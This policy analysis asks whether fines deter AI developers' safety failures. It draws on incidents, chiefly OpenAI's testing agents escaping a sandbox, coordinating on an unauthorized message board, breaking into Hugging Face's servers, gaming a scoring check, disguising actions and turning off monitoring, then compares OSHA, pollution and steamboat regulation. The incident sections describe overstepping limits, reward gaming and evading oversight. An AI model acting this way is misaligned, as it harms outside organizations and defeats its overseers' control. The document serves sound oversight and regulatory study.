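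Irregular, the contractor, gives its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. One test used an invented company whose name matched a real website, and Irregular attributed the missed match to human error. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing with thousands of simulations. Breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Monitoring software helped little because it also flagged the hacking that the models were supposed to do. Irregular shut down the affected test, expanded its manual reviews, and promised a clearer process for agreeing with customers on how each test is set up. That last promise suggests that each side could have assumed the other was handling the connection.

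Reason would probably call that assumption a mistake, and the missed name a slip or a lapse. The reviewers who dismissed warnings may have made honest mistakes or committed a routine violation, depending on what their instructions required. Google, by contrast, knew the facts and decided not to publish them. If the law had required a report, a penalty for failing to file one could have changed that decision.

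### When poor management saves money

Companies can choose how competent to be. They decide how many people check the safeguards, how quickly a contractor must finish, and whether to delay a launch for a late result. A company that saves money on all of these may never knowingly break a rule, but its failures still result partly from its spending decisions.

Suppose Elm could inspect every contractor's test environment for $2 million a year, which would reduce the annual chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. If the state penalizes half of all breaches, the inspections pay for themselves when

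0.15 × 0.5 × *F* > $2 million

or when the fine *F* is more than about $27 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would not be enough, but a fine on the scale of the EU's could be. So a penalty can reduce organizational failure even at a company where nobody intends to cheat.

This assumes that Elm knows how badly run it is. If its managers think the chance of a breach is only 6%, they will expect the inspections to reduce it by one percentage point, and the fine would have to exceed $400 million. Telling them the true figure would have the same effect as multiplying the fine by 15. Independent audits like those Illinois will require could therefore make a fine much more effective.

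Lack of money may not have been Anthropic's main problem. During a security drive that began in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort still missed the tests that outside companies ran. A fine might have led it to move twice as many engineers and still overlook those tests.

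Contractors also make it harder to decide whom to fine. SB 53 penalizes large frontier developers, and Irregular isn't one. A developer that expects to pay for its contractor's failures can demand better practices in return for its business, as Anthropic did without being fined. Since several developers share a contractor, one developer's demands may protect the others, but each may also leave the checking to its competitors.

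### When penalties produce paper

A company that fears a fine may spend money on looking careful. Elm could hire 20 compliance officers to write a procedure for checking internet connections and collect a signature for each check. Checking takes an hour and signing takes a few seconds, so testers with a deadline will be tempted to sign before they check. If this became routine, the company would have a new violation, but its records would be complete and show none.

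NASA's experience shows that safety procedures can fail even when people follow them sincerely. The agency held formal reviews, classified critical parts and justified every waiver in writing. Its engineers had to explain why they accepted damage, but their explanations also reassured everyone who read them later.

Critics found a similar weakness in Irregular's report. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who complained that the report included no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes, and gave outsiders no way to verify them. Irregular also never said how many incidents there had been. A regulator could require all of this information, though some might have to stay confidential to protect the victims.

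An auditor could go further and test the safeguard directly. For example, the auditor can test whether a supposedly isolated environment can reach the internet and get a definite answer without reading any policies. Many organizational safeguards are harder to test. To find out whether a warning would reach the person who can stop a launch, an auditor might have to send a false warning and see where it goes.

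### Bad management or a shared gap in knowledge

The similar accidents at four leading companies are not independent evidence that the whole industry is badly run. Irregular says the developers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, which would make them closer to one failure than to four. Each developer did separately trust Irregular's setup, but the fact that four capable companies did so could point to a danger that none of them had properly understood.

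A hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute offers some support for this explanation. In July, the institute deliberately gave models internet access for the test. Its report, quoted by Willison, found 19 instances of unsanctioned activity in 122 attempts, some of it aimed at real people and organizations. The institute said the attacks failed and that it knew of no real harm. It is a government body with no product to launch, so commercial pressure can't easily explain its decision to allow internet access. It may have misjudged what the models would do.

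Anthropic describes a similar misjudgment. It had assumed that tests with only fictional targets were harmless, and concluded that it needed to rethink that assumption as models become more capable.

But knowing that the connection was open required no new science. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular's monitoring trouble "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services." Woodward noticed that Irregular had explained the matching name in three incompatible ways: as an oversight, as a match too obscure to find, and as something that can happen when a new website appears after the test is written. Better management would fix an oversight, but a match too obscure to find is closer to an unavoidable limit. Catching a website that appears later takes repeated checks, which are easy once someone has thought of them.

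The failure to check the connection therefore looks mostly organizational, while the failure to foresee what models would do with it looks more like a misunderstood hazard. A developer that runs the same kind of test in 2027 will find it harder to plead misunderstanding, because Anthropic, Irregular and the AI Security Institute have now published what happened. If its managers go ahead knowing that nobody is checking the connection, they will be making the kind of decision that a fine can change.

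## Which view fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, a team of outside investigators and the state of California have all published accounts of the attack. These accounts describe in some detail what people at OpenAI knew beforehand, which is the evidence needed to choose between the three views.

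The attack began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research model it never meant to release. Both ran as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It relied on a "sandbox", a set of isolated computers, to contain the agents.

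About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

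### What people at OpenAI knew

The first warning that OpenAI describes came in late May. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 26 that around that time an internal team saw examples of agents in training getting internet access that OpenAI meant to block, and leaving messages for one another when they were supposed to work separately.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

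Four days later, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on building stronger sandboxes to contain AI agents. He warned that models might try to take control of a system "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to be helpful, according to The Stack. But the agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had connected to the sandbox on purpose.

The agents used that service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, canceled the agents' passwords, blocked the known weakness and told the software's maker. OpenAI then rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

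The leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But one team had seen agents posting messages in May, and the on-call staff had come across the board in June.

The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

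On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in their network. They found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again on July 20. Hugging Face replied that OpenAI's systems had also turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

Bonta writes in his complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert started the investigation, and Hugging Face helped confirm the connection. In both versions, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening.

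OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have helped. They read the reasoning its models write as they work, but OpenAI had focused them on internal coding rather than on research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack. Still, some of the agents' reasoning was explicit. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized."

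OpenAI also found a problem in the research model's training. During this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it appears to succeed, which makes it more likely to behave the same way again. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI says that when it reviewed its records after the attack, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs went on.

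### How predictable the attack was

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which suggests that everyone learned something new from it. Bonta's complaint, published by the California Attorney General's Office, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", suggesting OpenAI should have known this already.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had also expected something much smaller. She wrote afterward that she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for the answers to their tasks. She and her colleagues found hundreds of agents working together, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

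The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had produced them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. It would have been hard for anyone to predict that the agents would break into another company to get around a check that didn't exist.

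OpenAI didn't need to predict the attack in that much detail to have reason to contain its agents better. By July 7, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, communicate without permission and take over an internal service. Cotra had seen none of this when she formed her expectations, so her surprise is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected.

In a passage quoted by The Stack, the Financial Times reported after the attack that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". According to the newspaper, earlier tests had shown that models could escape their environments and attempt real damage. The quoted passage doesn't identify who gave the warning or who received it. If the warning was a memo to the executive who approved the tests, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI took the risk knowingly.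 If it was a remark that stayed within one research team, the attack would look more like the organizational failure in May.

The outside investigation can't settle which view fits, because it covers the agents in much more detail than the managers. Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all the records they studied dated from July 7 or later. Their assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

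They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents at work. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of AI models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

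They also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew still comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is described.

### California's lawsuit

In his complaint of November 16, Bonta goes further than OpenAI's report. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

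The first allegation matters more for the view that developers knowingly take risks. If an internal policy required OpenAI to stop the test in June, and the people who let it continue knew about the policy, they behaved much like Alder's managers. If they had never read the policy, OpenAI looks more like Elm. A court could find out which is true by examining the policies and staff messages from the time.

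International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 counts cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. But the figure is higher than the number OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

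International Business Times UK reports that the complaint also covers OpenAI's models accessing non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI learned of that access before July 7, it had another reason not to restart the tests.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's defense that it faces "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The breaches by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google support this defense somewhat. But several companies can neglect the same precaution, and none of those cases excuses OpenAI's decision to continue after its own warnings. Bonta wrote in his newsletter later that week that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

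One of Bonta's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.

The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. This claim could interest people who doubt that fines for breaking rules do much good. If a court can order a company to stop an activity because its risks outweigh its benefits, the state may not need to show that the company broke a specific safety rule. But a court could hardly stop Birch in time, because nobody knew Birch's model was dangerous.

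Bonta wants OpenAI to change its testing, surrender profits, and return any money or property it obtained through unfair competition. The civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation would apply separately to the two OpenAI organizations he names as defendants, so a violation by both would cost $5,000. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by both for each of the 700 agents in the attack, the total would be $3.5 million.

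The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he didn't bring a separate claim under SB 53.

One plausible reason is that a claim under SB 53 would probably depend on OpenAI's framework, whose wording the company already calls ambiguous. Others are that the older laws let Bonta challenge the testing itself and seek the company's profits, while SB 53 caps its penalties. None of this shows that OpenAI complied with SB 53, and no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

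### The decisions that led to the attack

The attack depended on a series of decisions and oversights, and a larger penalty would have affected some of them much more than others. The table's last column assumes the penalty was in place before May and OpenAI knew about it.

| What happened | Who knew what at the time | Did a rule apply? | Which view fits best? | Would a larger penalty have helped? |
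|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions | OpenAI knew that models cheat on tasks, but says it found these cases later | No specific rule is known | Misunderstood hazard | Probably not |
| OpenAI tested agents with fewer safeguards, in a sandbox connected to a vulnerable service | OpenAI chose the setup but didn't know about all the flaws in the service | Possibly OpenAI's own policies | Disputed: a known risk or a misunderstood hazard | Perhaps, by making stricter isolation worth the cost |
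| Leaders didn't know what a team had seen in late May | The team knew that agents had reached the internet and exchanged messages | Unclear | Organizational failure | Only if it led OpenAI to improve how warnings travel |
| OpenAI didn't monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests | OpenAI already used such monitoring elsewhere | Possibly OpenAI's own policies | Organizational failure or a known risk | Probably, if a rule required the monitoring |
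| The test continued after the June 27 alert | On-call staff knew about the message board and the movement through the network | Possibly OpenAI's own policies | Organizational failure | Perhaps, if staff had clear instructions to stop |
| OpenAI restarted testing on July 7 | Responders knew about the takeover of the service, but their leaders didn't know about the message board | Possibly OpenAI's own policies | Organizational failure, perhaps with a known risk | Perhaps, if managers doubted that the fix was enough |

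The column on rules is the least certain. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for a sandbox or specify when a test must stop. The EU's reporting and security duties may not help either, because they apply once a developer puts a model on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the research model behind most of the attack was never put on the market. Fines ten times larger would have made little difference to a decision that these laws didn't prohibit.

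The missing monitors are the best example of a failure that a rule and a penalty could have prevented. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company already had the technology, so extending the monitors to these tests would have taken money and computing power but no new research. A law could have required the monitors, and an auditor could have checked whether they were on.

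The failure in training is much harder to blame on a lack of incentives. OpenAI already wanted to stop its models from cheating, since a model that copies an answer hasn't learned to do the task. It says it had fixed the vast majority of the cheating it observed. The threat of a fine might have led OpenAI to hire more people to look for the rest, but they would have had to search millions of attempts without a clear line between cheating and a clever shortcut.

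The test itself also contributed, and that problem may have been easier to spot. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have kept many agents from looking for another way to pass. It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI had connected impossible tasks with hacking before July, so this looks mostly like a misunderstood hazard.

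The restart on July 7 is the hardest decision to classify. The responders had found a serious break-in, repaired the weakness they knew about and put new restrictions in place. If they thought that was enough, they would have seen little chance of paying a penalty, however large. If someone suspected that the agents would find another way out but restarted the test to save time, a penalty might have changed the decision.

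OpenAI could probably have afforded to wait a week. Even if waiting had delayed the launch of a model that raised its revenue by 1%, OpenAI would have lost between about $8 million and $13 million in sales, based on the two revenue estimates above. A 1% chance of a fine on the EU's scale would have outweighed that loss, but a fine for one violation of SB 53 would not have, even if it were certain.

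Better information might have achieved the same thing without a fine. If the team that saw agents on the internet in May had joined the discussion on July 7, the repair would have looked much less convincing. A penalty would then have had more effect too, because the managers would have had reason to expect trouble.

### What OpenAI did afterward

OpenAI shut down the research model's work by July 23, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says OpenAI also temporarily slowed some of its work to strengthen its safeguards. These expensive steps are what one would expect from a company like Elm that had discovered it was badly organized.

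OpenAI also changed who can stop a test. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the test in June, because the staff had already confirmed that the alert was real. The rule took little effort to write, so it is harder to excuse OpenAI for not having one earlier.

Other evidence reflects less well on OpenAI. In July, it dissolved the preparedness team responsible for its safety framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If he is right, the failure in May to pass on the warning may have been something OpenAI encouraged rather than an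 accident.

The pauses don't prove good intentions, since a calculating company would also want to look careful under public scrutiny. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama had sent it a subpoena, The Next Web reports. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of the consequences, or both. If fear played a part, that is some evidence that sanctions can influence OpenAI, though the pauses came before any court had imposed one.

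### Why the shares of blame exceed 100%

Splitting the attack into percentages, such as 60% organizational failure and 40% misunderstood hazard, would be misleading because several of the events in the table may have been necessary for it to happen. If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27 and kept it stopped, the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face in July. The same may be true if OpenAI had trained the model differently, or if monitors had caught the agents on July 10.

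Suppose that each of these changes, made alone, would have had the following chance of preventing the attack:

- keeping the tests stopped after July 5: 90%;
- monitoring the agents' reasoning: 70%;
- avoiding the rewards for getting around restrictions: 60%;
- telling the right people about the May observations: 50%.

These invented numbers add up to 270%, because they count the same prevented attack several times.

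This helps the case for penalties more than it might seem. Suppose a larger penalty would have done nothing about training but had a 30% chance of bringing about each of the other three changes. Multiplying gives a 27% chance of prevention from keeping the tests stopped, 21% from monitoring and 15% from passing on the warning. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them prevents the attack is

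1 − (0.73 × 0.79 × 0.85) ≈ 51%

So a penalty could have had a 50% chance of stopping an attack even if it had no effect on the misunderstood hazard that helped cause it. Even if nobody understood what the training was doing, that doesn't settle whether a penalty would have worked.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, though. A company that ignores one warning because it is in a hurry will probably ignore the next one for the same reason, so having three opportunities to stop the attack helps less. Suppose instead that the penalty has a 30% chance of making the whole company more careful, which would bring about all three changes, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of preventing the attack is then just under 30%.

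In its technical report, OpenAI similarly recommends several overlapping security protections that don't depend on one another. The same advice applies to organizations. An outside auditor, a monitoring team that doesn't report to the researchers and an engineer with authority to stop a test are less likely to fail together than three people who share a manager and a deadline.

### From this attack to a catastrophe

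OpenAI had many chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face. More than six weeks passed between the first sightings and the break-in, and the agents left plenty of evidence. Birch had no equivalent of June 27. A developer might get many warnings before a future catastrophe, as OpenAI did here, or none, and we can't tell from one case which is more common.

People also chose to study this attack because it ended badly. Nobody has published a comparable account of the alerts that OpenAI's staff handled well in June, or of the false alarms they were right to ignore. Letting the test continue looks careless if the on-call staff saw one alert like this all month, but it was a more ordinary mistake if they saw 100 and the other 99 were harmless. The 80 losses of control could help show which it was, but only if OpenAI discloses when they happened, how serious they were and when its staff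 learned of them.

Future incidents may be harder to reconstruct. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records evaluated. The examples were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than human investigators. But OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If agents become better at hiding their actions, a law that requires monitoring will prevent less than it would have in July, and a court will find it harder to establish what the developer could have known.

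The low stakes also make the case harder to interpret. The on-call staff were dealing with strange activity on a research network, and nobody's life appeared to be in danger. If the test had involved a biological weapon, they might have stopped it at once, or they might still have trusted the sandbox because it was supposed to be secure whatever was inside it.

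## What penalties have changed in other dangerous industries

Factories and power plants offer better evidence of how companies respond to penalties than the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody can rerun with a larger fine in place. Regulators have inspected and fined thousands of these sites over several decades, so researchers can compare those that were fined with similar ones that weren't.

### Reviews of the research

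In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) pooled earlier studies of how laws, punishments and inspections affect lawbreaking by companies and their managers. They grouped similar studies and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed toward less lawbreaking, but only four of those were statistically significant, meaning chance alone was unlikely to explain them.

The results for punishment alone were weak. Ten estimates that compared companies at a single point in time gave an average correlation of 0.083 between punishment and compliance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.18. Even if it is 0.083, punishment would account for less than 1% of the differences in compliance between companies.

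Results were somewhat better when studies looked at several measures together, such as the chances of prosecution and inspection. The average correlation for companies was then 0.114, which was statistically significant. The evidence on inspections and other routine regulation was contradictory. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large benefit on average, while 18 correlations averaged slightly in the opposite direction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up covering 58 studies, found that routine regulation was the only strategy that significantly deterred companies when used alone, and even that result was inconsistent.

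One reason for such results is that regulators concentrate on the firms with the worst records, which can make fines look useless in a simple comparison of fined and unfined firms. But this bias is not a good reason to think punishment works, because Simpson and colleagues found that less rigorous studies tended to show more deterrence than rigorous ones.

Research on pollution is more encouraging. In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded that inspections and penalties significantly reduce emissions as well as violations. The drop in emissions is reassuring because a company can reduce its recorded violations by hiding them.

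Fines may be the smaller part of what enforcement costs a polluter. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reports that after action by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2011, companies paid $168 million in fines but had to invest about $19 billion in pollution controls, more than 100 times as much.

*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented environmental managers with a series of hypothetical choices and found them equally sensitive to larger fines and to more likely ones. The deterrence condition predicts this because it multiplies the size of a penalty by its probability, although managers may choose differently when the money is real.

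### Separating the fine from the inspection

An inspector who tells a factory owner that a machine lacks a guard may prevent an injury without fining anyone. If injuries fall after an inspection, the owner may have responded to the threat of a fine or to the information. This matters for AI because information could be enough for a disorganized company like Elm, but probably not for Alder, which already knows what it skipped.

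*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California firms in dangerous industries, chosen at random for safety inspections, with 409 similar firms that were not chosen. According to a US Department of Labor review, injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26% after an inspection. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw and had to pick the comparison firms themselves.

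The same three researchers then studied a true lottery, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, had used to choose workplaces with unusually high injury rates for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports on 13,251 of these workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or by 4% at the workplaces OSHA inspected, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

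The 4% is probably an underestimate, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not chosen. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a 9% reduction over five years. It also calculates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully.

These studies measure the effect of the whole visit, including the advice, the order to fix things and any fine. To isolate the effect of the fine, other researchers have compared inspections that ended in a penalty with inspections that didn't. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* covers 6,842 large factories between 1979 and 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection with a penalty, and inspections without one appeared to have no effect. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*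 (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19–24% a year for two years.

This evidence for fines is weaker than it looks, because inspectors impose fines when they find something seriously wrong. Gray and Mendeloff (2002) note in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* that penalties and serious violations overlapped by 95–99% in their data. A factory that escaped a fine therefore usually had nothing serious to fix, so its injuries might not have fallen even if it had been fined. In many of the early 1980s inspections without penalties, the inspector checked the factory's injury records, saw that they were better than average, and left without looking at the machines.

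A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would be to find the same violation at 200 factories, order all of them to fix it, and fine 100 of them at random.

Reviews disagree about how strong the evidence is that penalties reduce workplace injuries. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covered 43 studies. The Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, reports that the review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. But another review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, calls the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence low to very low in quality. Its caution about fines seems right. Inspectors who can impose fines appear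 to reduce injuries, but nobody has shown how much of the reduction comes from the fines.

The size of the effect also changes over time. Gray and Mendeloff estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. They tested several explanations for the decline and couldn't settle on one.

Penalties may do little to reduce injuries across an industry even if they greatly reduce them at the penalized factories. In the 1979–85 study, penalized factories had 22% fewer injuries, but the researchers estimated that all of OSHA's enforcement together had reduced injuries in their sample by only about 2%. OSHA didn't reach most factories often enough. A regulator with only a handful of frontier developers to oversee could inspect each one every year.

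### When another company pays

Legislators also hope that a fine on one company will warn the others. Johnson (2020) tested this in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about companies whose fines reached a cutoff of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. With a $40,000 cutoff, a company fined $41,000 would get a press release and one fined $39,000 would not, even though they had probably behaved much the same. Any later difference in how other workplaces behave is therefore likely to come from the publicity.

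One press release led other nearby facilities to improve their compliance by 73%, according to JLC's *Study*. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect. These would cost about $714,000, based on the average of about $3,400 per inspection in OSHA's lottery program.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. That could be a powerful motive at an AI company whose engineers are hard to replace and have already signed open letters about safety. But the engineers would learn less from a press release than factory workers did, because national newspapers already cover frontier developers' accidents.

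Managers describe a gentler effect. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American firms about severe penalties for breaking environmental law. Only 42% could identify the leading case the researchers had in mind, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said they had acted on such news. Most of the firms were already complying, and Thornton and colleagues concluded that the news usually reassured them that obeying the law wasn't foolish and reminded them to check that their procedures still worked. Such a reminder would be useful to Elm, even though it has no wish to cheat.

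In a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38% of companies said they had made changes after hearing about inspections, 33% after hearing about technical help, and only 14% after hearing about penalties on other firms. Inspections are more common than penalties, so companies may have heard about them more often. Managers may also prefer not to admit that they feared a fine.

Company size also seems to matter. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries and found that deterrence mattered far more to small and medium-sized firms than to large ones. Haviland and colleagues found no effect from penalties at workplaces with more than 250 employees. Frontier developers are large companies, so both findings count against relying on fines.

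### Documented hazards that the rules left out

How much enforcement can achieve also depends on how many accidents involve a broken rule. The US Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone. Its report *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers chemicals that may be safe to store separately but can explode or release toxic gas when mixed or overheated. The Board identified 167 serious accidents of this type in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, which killed 108 people.

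More than half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that the main federal rules on preventing major chemical accidents did not cover, and more than 90% involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. That means at least 84 accidents involved uncovered chemicals and at least 151 involved documented hazards, so at least 68, or about 40%, involved both.

Those 68 accidents involved hazards that anyone could have looked up but that no applicable rule covered, so they were neither willful violations nor the result of unknown hazards. A plant's engineers may never have checked for the hazard, may have checked and failed to tell the operators, or may have known about the danger and thought it too unlikely to worry about. A fine could have influenced each of these decisions if it had applied.

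American employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards, which can include unlisted chemicals, but a general duty gives a plant manager much less guidance than a specific rule. The main OSHA rule relied on a list of dangerous chemicals, and a list works badly when the danger depends on what else is in the tank and how hot it gets. The Board recommended that OSHA broaden the rule. If the law had required every plant to search the literature before mixing chemicals, a plant that skipped the search would have broken the law.

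AI developers could face a similar duty to test for every hazard that other developers or researchers have published, such as models answering dangerous questions written in Morse code. But the duty would probably prevent a smaller share of accidents than in the chemical industry, because chemists have been publishing their accidents for well over a century, while much of what AI developers learn about their models is never published.

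### Steamboat boilers

Boilers on early American steamboats often exploded, and engineers disagreed about why. Some blamed ordinary steam pressure. Others thought that water turned into an explosive gas when it touched red-hot iron, in which case a stronger boiler might not help. In 1830, the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, began to investigate, partly with money from the US Treasury. Its researchers burst boilers on purpose and found evidence against the gas theory. They also showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to cause a violent explosion. By 1837, they had published their results and recommended rules for building and running boilers.

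Congress made little use of this work when it passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, about ten weeks after an explosion on the *Moselle* left some 150 people dead or missing. The Act required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and each inspector applied his own standard.

The Act was much more specific about punishment. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years in prison. If passengers sued the owner, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. The law therefore threatened both the company and the individuals responsible, an approach Arlen and Kornhauser might support.

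Explosions continued. In 1848, the Commissioner of Patents counted 233 since 1816, with 2,562 deaths. That total covers years before and after the Act, so we can't tell from it whether the Act saved anyone. But there is good reason to doubt that harsher punishment was the most important remedy. The engineer worked next to the boiler and was likely to be among the first to die if it exploded. The threat of prison gave him little extra reason to be careful, and it didn't help him judge how much pressure the iron could bear. Punishment may have mattered more for owners, who were often safe on shore, and for captains, who might knowingly accept a risk to beat a rival.

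In August 1852, Congress passed a second law that set rules for steamboat owners and crews. It specified boiler materials and limited boiler pressure. Inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water under pressure, which makes a weak boiler leak instead of exploding. Pilots and engineers had to show they were competent before getting a license. The Act also prohibited tampering with safety equipment, though it didn't explicitly prohibit racing.

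Historians generally credit the 1852 Act with making steamboats safer, but the death figures are hard to interpret. Congress acted after several terrible accidents, so the following years would probably have seen fewer deaths even without a new law. Railroads were also taking passengers away from the rivers. And the Act changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the pressure test, the licenses or the fear of losing one.

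The worst disaster came 13 years later, in April 1865, when the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the deaths vary, but a common one is about 1,700, two-thirds of the number the Commissioner had counted over 33 years. The 1852 Act looks like a success if the *Sultana* is left out, but much less so if it is included. Judging any law by how many catastrophes follow it raises the same problem.

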